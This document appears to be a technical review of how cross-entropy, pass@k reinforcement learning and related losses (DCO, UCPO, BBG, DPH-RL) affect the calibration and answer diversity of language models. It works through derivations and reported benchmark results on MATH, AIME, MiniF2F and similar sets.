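$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 1.5^{1/(k-1)} .$$

At k = 2 the right-hand side is 1.5 and q is 0.6. At k = 4 it is the cube root of 1.5, about 1.145, and q is 0.534. As k grows, the right-hand side approaches 1 and q approaches 0.5.

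| Best for | Share of A | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| k = 2 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.933 |
| k = 4 | 0.534 | 0.507 | 0.939 |
| very large k | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.938 |

The k = 4 solution has a pass@1 9 points lower than the k = 1 solution and a pass@4 34 points higher. Most of that gain comes from sampling B at all, since the k = 2 solution already reaches a pass@4 of 0.933.

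With two possible answers, the sampling probabilities that maximize pass@k equal the model's beliefs at k = 2, but this generally isn't true with more answers. For any number of answers, with beliefs $b_i$ and sampling probabilities $q_i$, pass@k is $1-\sum_i b_i(1-q_i)^k$. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to answer A and 0.04 to each of ten rivals. The best sampling probability for A is 0.61 at k = 4, close to the model's belief, but 0.10 at k = 256, when each rival gets 0.09. For large k, the best sampling probabilities are therefore flatter than the model's beliefs. How large k has to be depends on how many answers are plausible.

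All this assumes a verifier that can recognise B when B is right. A majority vote can't do that. Its answer is right with probability 0.6 if it is A and 0.4 if it is B, so the best q is 1 for every k.

### What ordinary training aims for

With the same beliefs, the average cross-entropy loss is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at q = 0.6. The optimal sampling probabilities under cross-entropy therefore match the beliefs, while the optimum for reinforcement learning on pass@1 is q = 1. The optimum for pass@k with a large k is a flatter distribution than either.

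Nakkiran and colleagues found roughly this difference between cross-entropy and reinforcement learning in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, had well-calibrated sampling probabilities in nearly all cases when they answered directly. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters. The proposed explanation is that pretraining should find simple changes that lower the loss, and correcting miscalibration is one of them. For example, a model that gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on questions where it is right 60% of the time could lower its loss by making that answer slightly less probable.

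Many models with further post-training were overconfident. Of the three versions of Mistral-7B that the paper compared, only the one with both supervised fine-tuning and preference training was badly miscalibrated. The other two were the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

The explanation holds only if a model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. Written reasoning makes this hard, and base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school arithmetic, their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the others. So a model's sampling probabilities can be flatter than its accuracy warrants even without training for pass@k.

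### Overconfidence from fine-tuning on mathematics

Training with cross-entropy produces calibrated probabilities only with enough fresh data. Fine-tuning often uses several passes over a small dataset, and the loss on that dataset keeps falling until every reference answer has probability 1.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen and colleagues tracked this process on MATH. They trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems to write the final answer without any reasoning, and tested it on 500 others.

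| Passes over the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%. On the 2024 AIME, an invitational competition outside the training data, the smaller model's pass@4k fell from 80.5% to 35.8%.

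The high figures are weaker evidence of mathematical ability than they seem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 4,000 uniform guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time. The verifier in these experiments effectively checks answers against a key, so it accepts lucky guesses. The falling numbers are still good evidence that the samples became less varied, but they don't show that the model lost the ability to solve the problems.

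Chen and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave its greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step. This probability shifted towards 1 with each pass. By the end, only a small share of the highly confident answers were right, so further samples mostly repeated the same mistakes. The model's ranking of answers was more reliable. Accuracy fell fairly steadily from the first to the last of its 16 most probable answers. Chen and colleagues call this "approximately well calibrated", but the description applies only to the order of the answers, because the probabilities themselves were far too high.

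"Overconfident" can therefore mean more confident than accuracy warrants, which is a calibration error, or more confident than is best for pass@N. Even a perfectly calibrated model is overconfident for pass@N when N is large enough. The fine-tuned Llama was overconfident in both senses.

Supervised fine-tuning can make confidence scores more or less useful. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models and three tasks before and after fine-tuning. The scores became worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones in 112 of the 216 cases and better in the other 104. These results measure ranking, and a model can rank outputs well while being much too confident overall. After fine-tuning, scores based on the model's probabilities tended to become overconfident, while scores based on agreement between several outputs tended to become underconfident.

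### Why easy problems do the damage

Chen and colleagues also looked for the training problems that caused coverage (pass@N at large N) to fall. At two points during the first epoch, they took batches of problems that the model had not yet seen and computed the weight change that cross-entropy training would make. They then measured whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the test loss, defined as the negative logarithm of pass@256.

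When the first pass was 11% complete, training on problems of any difficulty level lowered the test loss. At 86%, level 2 problems no longer helped, and level 1 problems, the easiest, raised it. This fits the derivation for two answers. Cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of answers that 256 samples would already find, and the added confidence carries over to problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong. Memorisation can't be the cause, because the model had never seen these problems.

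The same paper derives upper and lower limits on how confident the best model for pass@N should be. The derivation ranks answers by the model's confidence and assumes that the accuracy at each rank is known. In the plotted case, the top answer is right half the time and the second a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, a lower-ranked answer is right or none is. The best probability for the top answer is between 0.60 and 0.67 at N = 2, between 0.43 and 0.56 at N = 4, and between 0.34 and 0.50 at N = 100. With only two possible answers, the upper and lower limits are equal and match the values derived above.

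### A loss that stops rewarding confidence

To limit overconfidence, Chen and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with direct coverage optimization (DCO), which uses the negative logarithm of pass@N:

$$\ell_N = -\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right).$$

Here p is the probability of the reference answer. The derivative of this loss with respect to p is $-N(1-p)^{N-1}/(1-(1-p)^N)$, and that of cross-entropy, −log p, is −1/p. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor that multiplies the ordinary gradient:

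$$F = \frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}.$$

At N = 1, F is always 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger N, F is close to 1 when p is tiny and falls towards 0 as p rises past 1/N. With N = 256, F is 0.58 at p = 1/256 and 0.03 at p = 0.02, so training almost stops raising an answer's probability once it reaches 2%.

DCO behaves like cross-entropy for rare answers. Unlike pass@k reinforcement learning, DCO can also learn from problems where every sample would fail, because the training data supplies the right answer. In the two-answer problem with N = 4, the DCO loss is lowest at q = 0.531, very close to the 0.534 that maximises pass@4.

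On MATH, models trained with DCO at N = 256 were much less confident in their greedy answers than the cross-entropy model, and larger values of N lowered confidence further. For any number of test samples, the best model was one trained with N near that number, and models trained for large N did poorly with few samples. The training also swapped any problem with F below 0.3 for a new one to keep enough useful examples in each batch, so the method works partly by filtering out problems that the model already handles.

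In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct, starting from a model already trained for two epochs on MATH with cross-entropy.

| Training loss | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| Coverage, N = 4 | 15.2% | 30.5% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| Coverage, N = 16 | 14.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
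| Coverage, N = 64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The standard errors are about 2 points, so the differences at pass@1 and pass@4 could be noise, but the gain of nearly 8 points at pass@64 is less likely to be noise.

They also derived a loss for majority voting, which gives most weight to problems where the right answer is close to winning the vote. Training for a vote among 16 samples raised accuracy with that vote from 23.6% to 25.9%. Accuracy with one sample did not fall (22.4%, against 21.9% for cross-entropy), as one would expect, since majority voting does not benefit from unlikely answers.

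### Theorem proving and written reasoning

Theorem proving is a better test of coverage because Lean can check proofs without an answer key. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math to write proofs one step at a time, with Lean checking each step before the next. Applying DCO to whole proofs with N = 4k raised the success rate on MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, only from 37.4% to 38.7%.

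They then applied the loss to each step, with a separate setting $N_{\text{eff}}$. Training stops raising a step's probability soon after it passes $1/N_{\text{eff}}$, so the model spreads its attempts over roughly $N_{\text{eff}}$ options at each step. A proof with $m$ steps then has a probability of about $N_{\text{eff}}^{-m}$. With $N_{\text{eff}} = 8$ and four steps, that is 1 in 4,096, so finding the proof takes about 4,096 attempts on average, which is about the whole sampling budget. $N_{\text{eff}}$ can therefore be large for short proofs but must be smaller for longer ones.

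Changing the width of a single model helped little. The best settings reached 56.5% on theorems from Lean's mathematical library and 39.5% on MiniF2F, compared with 55.6% and 37.4% for cross-entropy. Pooling the attempts of five models with different widths did much better, reaching 62.2% and 43.6%. A cross-entropy model given the same total number of attempts reached 57.0% and 39.5%. But those attempts all came from one trained model, so some of the gain may come from combining separately trained models rather than from varying the width.

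For problems with written reasoning, p is the total probability of all lines of reasoning that end in the right answer, which no one can compute exactly. Chen and colleagues estimated p by sampling 64 solutions per problem, and they skipped problems that the model solved more than 10% of the time. They estimate that generating the samples takes about ten times as much computation as the training step.

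| Passes | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | Coverage, N = 64 | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | Coverage, N = 64 | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

Cross-entropy did far less harm here than when the model answered directly. Its pass@64 peaked at 61.7% after three passes and then fell by less than a point. Confidence in the most common answer also rose less, which supports the idea that overconfidence caused the larger fall when the model answered directly. After five passes, DCO scored 3.4 points higher on pass@64 but 2.1 points lower on pass@1, so a developer who can't check the answers would be better off with cross-entropy.

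### Listing several answers in one output

Flattening covers several answers inefficiently because independent samples often repeat one another. In the two-answer problem, the best possible pass@2 with independent samples is 0.76, but a model that listed A and B once each would always include the right answer. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) gives a general limit for k samples that are each right with probability p. The chance that at least one is right is at most min(1, kp), however the samples depend on one another. At p = 1/k that limit is 1, while independent samples reach only about 0.63 when k is large.

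Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to use this room. The model reasons once and then lists K different answers, three in the main experiments. Its reward is the number of listed answers that are correct:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ is correct}],$$

and a list with duplicates earns nothing. If a question has only one right answer, the reward is 1 when the list contains it and 0 otherwise, which is pass@K for a list instead of independent samples.

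A second version also has the model state a confidence $c_i$ for each answer. It subtracts the Brier score, which is the average of $(c_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \text{ is correct}])^2$, from the reward. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which is smallest when $c = p$, so the model earns the most by giving honest estimates.

The experiments covered medical diagnosis from a list of symptoms (DDXPlus), where several diagnoses can count as correct; trivia questions with some of the supporting text removed (HotPotQA), each with one right answer; and writing short programs (MBPP). The table gives the accuracy of the first listed answer and the ECE of its stated confidence.

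| Reward | DDXPlus accuracy | DDXPlus ECE | HotPotQA accuracy | HotPotQA ECE | MBPP accuracy | MBPP ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with Brier score | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Three answers | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with Brier score | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

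On medical diagnosis, training for three answers raised the average number of correct diagnoses in a set of three from 0.62 to 0.79, and generating the set took 43% fewer tokens than three separate responses. But it lowered the accuracy of the first answer by 8 points, or 12 points in the version with confidence. Listing three answers may itself cause much of this drop, since the model trained for one answer also got its first answer right only 42% of the time when merely prompted to list three.

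Training for lists did not make the first answer less accurate on trivia. Given the same prompt for three answers, the model included the right one 27% of the time after training for lists and 23% after training for single answers. The large gain on programming is less impressive than it looks because the baseline was weak. Single-answer training left the model at 29%, below the 34% that the untrained model reached when prompted for a list.

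### Calibration after training for a set

Even without the Brier score, the three-answer reward left stated confidence better calibrated than the one-answer reward did, with a lower ECE on all three tasks. The trivia result is the most relevant because the reward there was equivalent to pass@3. On that task, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.38 with no change in accuracy. But a model that has to rate three competing answers may give the first a lower number because it divides its confidence among them. That would reduce overconfidence without making the model better at telling which answers are right.

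On the trivia task, the lists contained the right answer 27% of the time, so the three confidences should have added up to about 0.27 on average. Puri and colleagues found that the model instead strongly tended to make them add up to 1, despite training with the Brier score. The three-answer model had an ECE of 0.31, against 0.13 for the model trained to give single answers with the same kind of penalty.

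*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely reason. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes. If nearly all its stated confidences fall on a few values before training, it rarely writes the others and gets little signal to move towards them. In the paper's experiments, a calibration reward lowered ECE, but stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

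Very few studies directly measure calibration after pass@k reinforcement learning with independent samples, the method described in the previous section. Studies of this method usually report accuracy at different values of k. For example, Ousherovitch and Tewari found that training for pass@16 raised pass@32 on MATH from 35.8% to 40.0% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but their main results do not include calibration error. The trivia experiment is the closest substitute, but it measures only stated confidence, in a model that writes its answers as a list.

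There is little reason to expect a pass@k reward to affect stated confidence directly. A reward that depends only on correctness doesn't change with the confidence the model states. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that such a reward favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, and the same reasoning applies to pass@k. Stated confidence could still drift as the model's other behaviour changes.

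Sampling probabilities should change more. In the two-answer problem, A is right 60% of the time. The k = 1 solution always samples A, which is 40 points too high, while the k = 4 solution samples it 53% of the time, which is 7 points too low. Moderate values of k might therefore improve calibration compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. With many plausible answers and a large k, the error could be severe, as in the example where a model samples an answer 10% of the time despite assigning it a 60% chance of being correct. Researchers could test this by applying the sampling procedure of Nakkiran and colleagues to two copies of one model, one trained for pass@1 and the other for pass@k.

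A developer who wants to use agreement among samples as a sign of correctness needs the opposite of training for pass@k with a large k. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model for repeating right answers across samples but not wrong ones. A model trained for large-k pass@k would instead tend to produce a right answer only slightly more often than competing answers. A verifier could still find the right answer, but agreement would be a weak sign that the most common answer is right.

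## How ordinary reinforcement learning narrows the candidate pool

After ordinary RLVR, a model usually solves more problems than it did before training when given one attempt at each, but often solves fewer when given hundreds. Researchers call this pattern "diversity collapse", where pass@1 rises during training while pass@k falls at large k. Overconfidence from repeated supervised training can produce a similar pattern, but RLVR also causes it through a separate mechanism.

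Pass@k on a prompt rises with p, the probability that a single sample is correct, so average pass@k can fall only if p falls on some prompts. A full explanation therefore has to show both why the model loses variety on the problems it trains on and why that loss makes it worse at other problems.

### How one correct solution crowds out the others

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.4 and by method B with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails. In a group of eight samples, A appears 3.2 times on average and B 0.8 times, and 43% of groups contain no B. GRPO gives every correct sample in a group the same positive advantage, so A receives four times as much reinforcement as B.

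Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, work out what happens when this repeats. For two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$, the expected change in their log-ratio after one update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\,A^+K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big),$$

where K is the group size, $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct sample and η is the step size. The more probable solution pulls ahead, which widens the gap and makes it pull ahead faster. Once a solution's probability is far below 1/K, it almost never appears in a group. It then gets no reinforcement and loses probability whenever the others gain. With eight samples, a solution with probability 0.01 appears in only 8% of groups.

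The formula assumes that each solution has its own adjustable score, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them. The drift also slows as training succeeds. Under GRPO, $A^+$ is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which falls from 1 at p = 0.5 to 0.33 at p = 0.9, and is zero when every sample is correct.

Under the average updates in the example above, B loses probability mostly late in training. Its probability first rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11, because both methods take probability from the wrong answers. It then falls to about 0.08 when p reaches 0.9, and below 0.05 when p reaches 0.98. This last increase in p removes almost half of B's remaining probability, more than B lost while p rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

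Lochab and colleagues checked the mechanism in a small simulation with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most probable one took over in all five runs. When they started with equal probabilities, one still took over in every run, the first output in three runs and the other two in one run each. Random differences in the first few groups were enough to start one output's takeover.

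### Why the reward does not prevent it

The reward in RLVR depends only on whether an answer is correct, so the expected reward on a prompt is p, the total probability of correct answers. A model that always answers correctly gets the maximum reward whether it uses one solution every time or a hundred solutions equally often. Lochab and colleagues state this as a theorem that every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers maximises the objective. The reward doesn't favour a varied policy over a collapsed one, so which one training produces depends on the sampling dynamics. The pass@k objective doesn't favour varied policies either.

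The collapse does no harm on the training problem. In the example, p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, so pass@k rose as well. But on a different problem, where method A fails and only B works, a model that has stopped trying B will have a lower p than it had before training.

Lochab and colleagues make this argument precise by supposing that some change disables up to s of the m correct solutions, and asking which policy keeps the most probability in the worst case. The uniform policy does, keeping 1 − s/m. With four solutions and one disabled, it keeps 0.75, while a policy that relied only on the disabled solution keeps none. This justifies an even spread if nobody knows which methods will carry over to new problems, but it is no longer the best choice if some methods carry over much better than others.

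### Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization

The proposed remedy, UCPO, adds a penalty for uneven use of correct solutions. Let q(y) be a solution's share of the correct probability, π(y)/p, and let u be the uniform distribution over correct solutions. For each prompt, UCPO maximises

$$\log p - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)=\sum_y u(y)\log\frac{u(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far q is from uniform. It is zero when all shares are equal and grows without limit as any share approaches zero. The gradient then weights each correct solution by $(1-\tau)\,q(y)+\tau\,u(y)$, whereas ordinary training uses q(y) alone.

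UCPO keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct samples in a group, but gives a larger share of it to the less probable ones. Suppose a group has two correct samples, one four times as probable as the other. GRPO gives each sample half of the total. With τ = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, UCPO gives 44% to the more probable sample and 56% to the less probable one.

An ordinary entropy bonus also spreads probability, but it includes wrong answers. When all eight samples are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero, so the update comes only from the bonus, which moves the model towards wrong answers. In a test of four bonus strengths on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best raised average pass@64 by only 0.2 points.

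The main experiments trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives percentages averaged over the benchmarks. The pass@k column gives results for the method of Zhipeng Chen and colleagues, which rescales GRPO's advantages.

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | Pass@k training pass@1 | Pass@k training pass@64 | UCPO pass@1 | UCPO pass@64 |
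|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 74.8 | 35.1 | 77.9 | 39.7 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 79.7 | 42.7 | 79.9 | 47.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 68.4 | 28.8 | 71.1 | 33.9 | 73.2 |

UCPO gained 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO at pass@64. At pass@1, it lost 2 points on the smallest model and stayed within 0.3 points of GRPO on the other two. Pass@k training gained less at pass@64 and lost 5 to 7 points at pass@1. The largest single gain, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, is four problems out of 30. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it shows that UCPO loses less coverage than GRPO but not whether it loses any.

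The method's weights depend on the probability of each complete text, which may limit what it preserves. Two solutions of a thousand tokens each can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so the formula, taken literally, gives nearly all of the τ share to the least probable correct text in the group. That text may use a rare approach, but it may also be a long-winded version of the usual one.

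### Variety in wording, method and final answer

Two samples can follow the same steps in different words, or reach the same answer by different methods, such as algebra and a geometric argument. They can also end in different answers, of which at most one is usually right. New wording doesn't help a verifier, but different answers help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and different methods help when its most likely method fails.

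On a single problem, pass@k depends only on p, so it measures none of these directly. Over a whole benchmark, pass@k at large k mostly counts the problems where p is not far below 1/k. With 256 samples, a problem with p = 0.01 counts as solved 92% of the time, one with p = 0.001 23% of the time, and one with p = 0.0001 3% of the time. A falling pass@256 therefore means that p has dropped to around 0.001 or less on more problems, and loss of method variety is one of several possible causes.

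To compare solution methods more closely, Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in each correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average share was 0.182 after GRPO, 0.187 after pass@k training and 0.215 after UCPO. With the entropy bonus it was 0.154, lower than with plain GRPO, so more randomness among tokens did not make correct solutions more varied. The measure is imperfect because it counts a rearranged equation as a new one.

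### Base models at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of narrowing. It compares RLVR-trained models with the models they were trained from. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with GRPO-trained versions that other researchers had released. The six benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME.

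The trained models scored higher at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models trained specifically for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. The base models also overtook the trained models on visual mathematics problems and in code generation, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

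In a controlled run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Success rates on Minerva show how both can happen. After training, more problems had a rate near 1, fewer had a low rate such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had a rate of exactly 0.

The mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate under 5%. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing does not explain the GSM8K results, but the AIME sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

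Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only part of the loss. If the missing solutions had just been slightly less probable versions of the usual ones, the higher temperature would have brought them back.

Yue and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from these results, that current RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model bounds what the trained model can do. As further evidence, they reported that the AIME problems the trained model solved were almost a subset of those the base model solved. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions a low perplexity, meaning that it predicted their tokens well on average.

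The perplexity argument is weak because it rests on two AIME problems and because an average over tokens can hide the one step that matters. If the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a single decisive token in a 1,000-token solution, that token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%. The solution would still look likely by this measure, even though the base model would almost never generate it.

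### The overtraining analysis

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@k falls but interpret the fall differently. They note that training uses only a small number of samples per problem. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the natural estimate of its success rate p is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of $1-(7/8)^{256}$, within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. They call such updates overtraining, relative to pass@256. By this standard, most updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining from the first pass over the data.

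A group of eight can contain one success even when p is far below 1/8. A problem with p = 0.001 yields a success in about 0.8% of groups, and its pass@256 is only 0.23. But the estimate of p is good enough for the argument unless the training set consists mostly of such problems. The opposite case, in which a solvable problem yields no successes, is more common. A problem with a pass@256 of 0.99 produces eight failures in a row 87% of the time, so a group without a success is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach.

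Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) over about 7,500 problems from MATH. By the end, 64% of the training weight fell on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight, up from 16%. Success on the training problems kept rising after epoch 5, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on held-out MATH problems stayed near 72%. Over the same last 15 epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose 0.4 points, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples) fell 4.6 points, from 75.2% to 70.6%.

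This timing matches the two-method example, in which the rarer method lost most of its probability after the model had become reliable. The saturation argument alone shows only that the extra updates cannot help on the problems where they occur. The drop in performance on other problems must come through the shared weights. The paper measures this drop but does not trace it to particular methods that the model stopped using.

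### New abilities or concentrated old ones

Even if most updates lower pass@256, a model could learn to solve some new problems while solving fewer overall. Chen, Zheng and colleagues looked for such gains among 265 held-out problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once. After 20 epochs, it solved 38 of them but no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

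Many of those gains could be luck. If p never changes and the two models produce one correct answer between them, that answer is equally likely to come from either. If they produce five, the chance that all five come from a given model is only 3%. At epoch 20, just three of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more correct answers, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before training. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the losses are clearly real. Three gains with five or more correct answers, out of 265 problems, are weak evidence of new ability.

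The second test restricted training to problems on which all eight attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal for such a group, so this version gave each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, which lowers its probability. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate.

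This result shows that reinforcement learning need not reduce coverage, and that whether it does depends largely on the choice of problems. It is less convincing as evidence of new reasoning, because the model never received a reward for a correct solution in this run. The model only learned to avoid wrong answers that it gave often, which moves probability towards answers that it gave rarely. Those may include correct answers that the base model would have found with more samples.

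The two papers show that ordinary RLVR on models of this size mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find, and that it loses some others. They do not show whether RLVR can add abilities, because a total that combines gains and losses can hide the gains. They also do not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning, since the controlled runs used 7-billion-parameter models and a few thousand problems.

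Part of the disagreement is about what it means to say that the base model "can solve" a problem. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so the claim is only meaningful for a stated number of samples. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem in one sample from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Yue and colleagues would see this as better sampling of an old ability when the number of samples is very large, while someone who draws ten samples would see the model usually solve a problem that it could not solve before.

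### Stopping earlier and choosing different problems

The simplest remedies for overtraining are to stop training once held-out pass@1 levels off, or to skip problems that the model already solves most of the time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also propose Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much a higher p would probably add to pass@16, given the number of successes in eight attempts. Problems with no success get 67% of the weight, those with one success get 23%, and those with four or more get none. BBG estimates the pass@k weight derived earlier, while allowing for uncertainty about p. Unlike the pass@k methods described there, it also learns from groups without a success, by penalising the wrong answers.

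The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages. All the trained versions reduce the weight on correct answers to 0.3, which already preserves some variety.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
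| Skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Stopping early recovered most of the lost pass@256 on OlympiadBench and half of it on Minerva, and kept most of the gain at pass@1. BBG brought pass@256 back to the base model's level but not meaningfully above it. Each row is a single run, and the paper reports both 73.7 and 74.6 for the 20-epoch version on OlympiadBench. The differences between the last two rows are therefore hard to interpret, though the gap between them and the full schedule is probably real.

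Like skipping easy problems, adding new ones should help by reducing repeated updates on problems the model already solves. The new problems must be suitably difficult, though. Qu and colleagues found that the model learned little from problems it almost never solved unless it was given hints from a human solution.

### A different divergence penalty

Many RLVR runs penalize the trained model $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the usual penalty may not protect variety. This penalty, the reverse KL divergence, averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers, so an answer that the model has stopped producing drops out of the average. The forward KL divergence averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the starting model's answers instead, so every answer that the trained model has stopped producing adds to the penalty.

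Suppose the starting model uses two methods equally often and the trained model uses them 99% and 1% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. If the second method disappears, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. UCPO puts the uniform distribution first in its penalty for the same reason.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPH-RL, a training method based on this difference. Before training, the method samples answers from the starting model and sets aside the problems that the model solves almost every time. On those problems, it gives no reward and only penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the forward KL or a related symmetric measure. With the forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers. On all other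 problems, the method uses ordinary reinforcement learning without the penalty.

Li and colleagues report that their method achieved higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO in experiments on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with the reverse KL or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

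It is not clear how much of the gain comes from the forward KL itself, because DPH-RL also stops rewarding the model on easy problems. In the overtraining experiments, skipping such problems was enough to recover much of the lost coverage. Comparing DPH-RL with a version that simply drops the easy problems would separate the two effects.

### Smoothing individual tokens

SimKO, a method from 2025, changes the update for individual tokens at points where the model is unsure what to write next, according to *SofT-GRPO* (2025). In a correct sample, it shares the reinforcement among the most probable tokens at that point instead of giving it all to the one the model picked. In a wrong sample, it penalises the most probable token more than the rest.

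The asymmetry addresses a side effect of ordinary penalties. Lowering the probability of an unlikely token moves most of the freed probability to the token that was already most likely, so even punishing mistakes can concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens. In *SofT-GRPO*'s experiments with ordinary GRPO, this concentration went so far that the entropy of the token probabilities fell to nearly zero.

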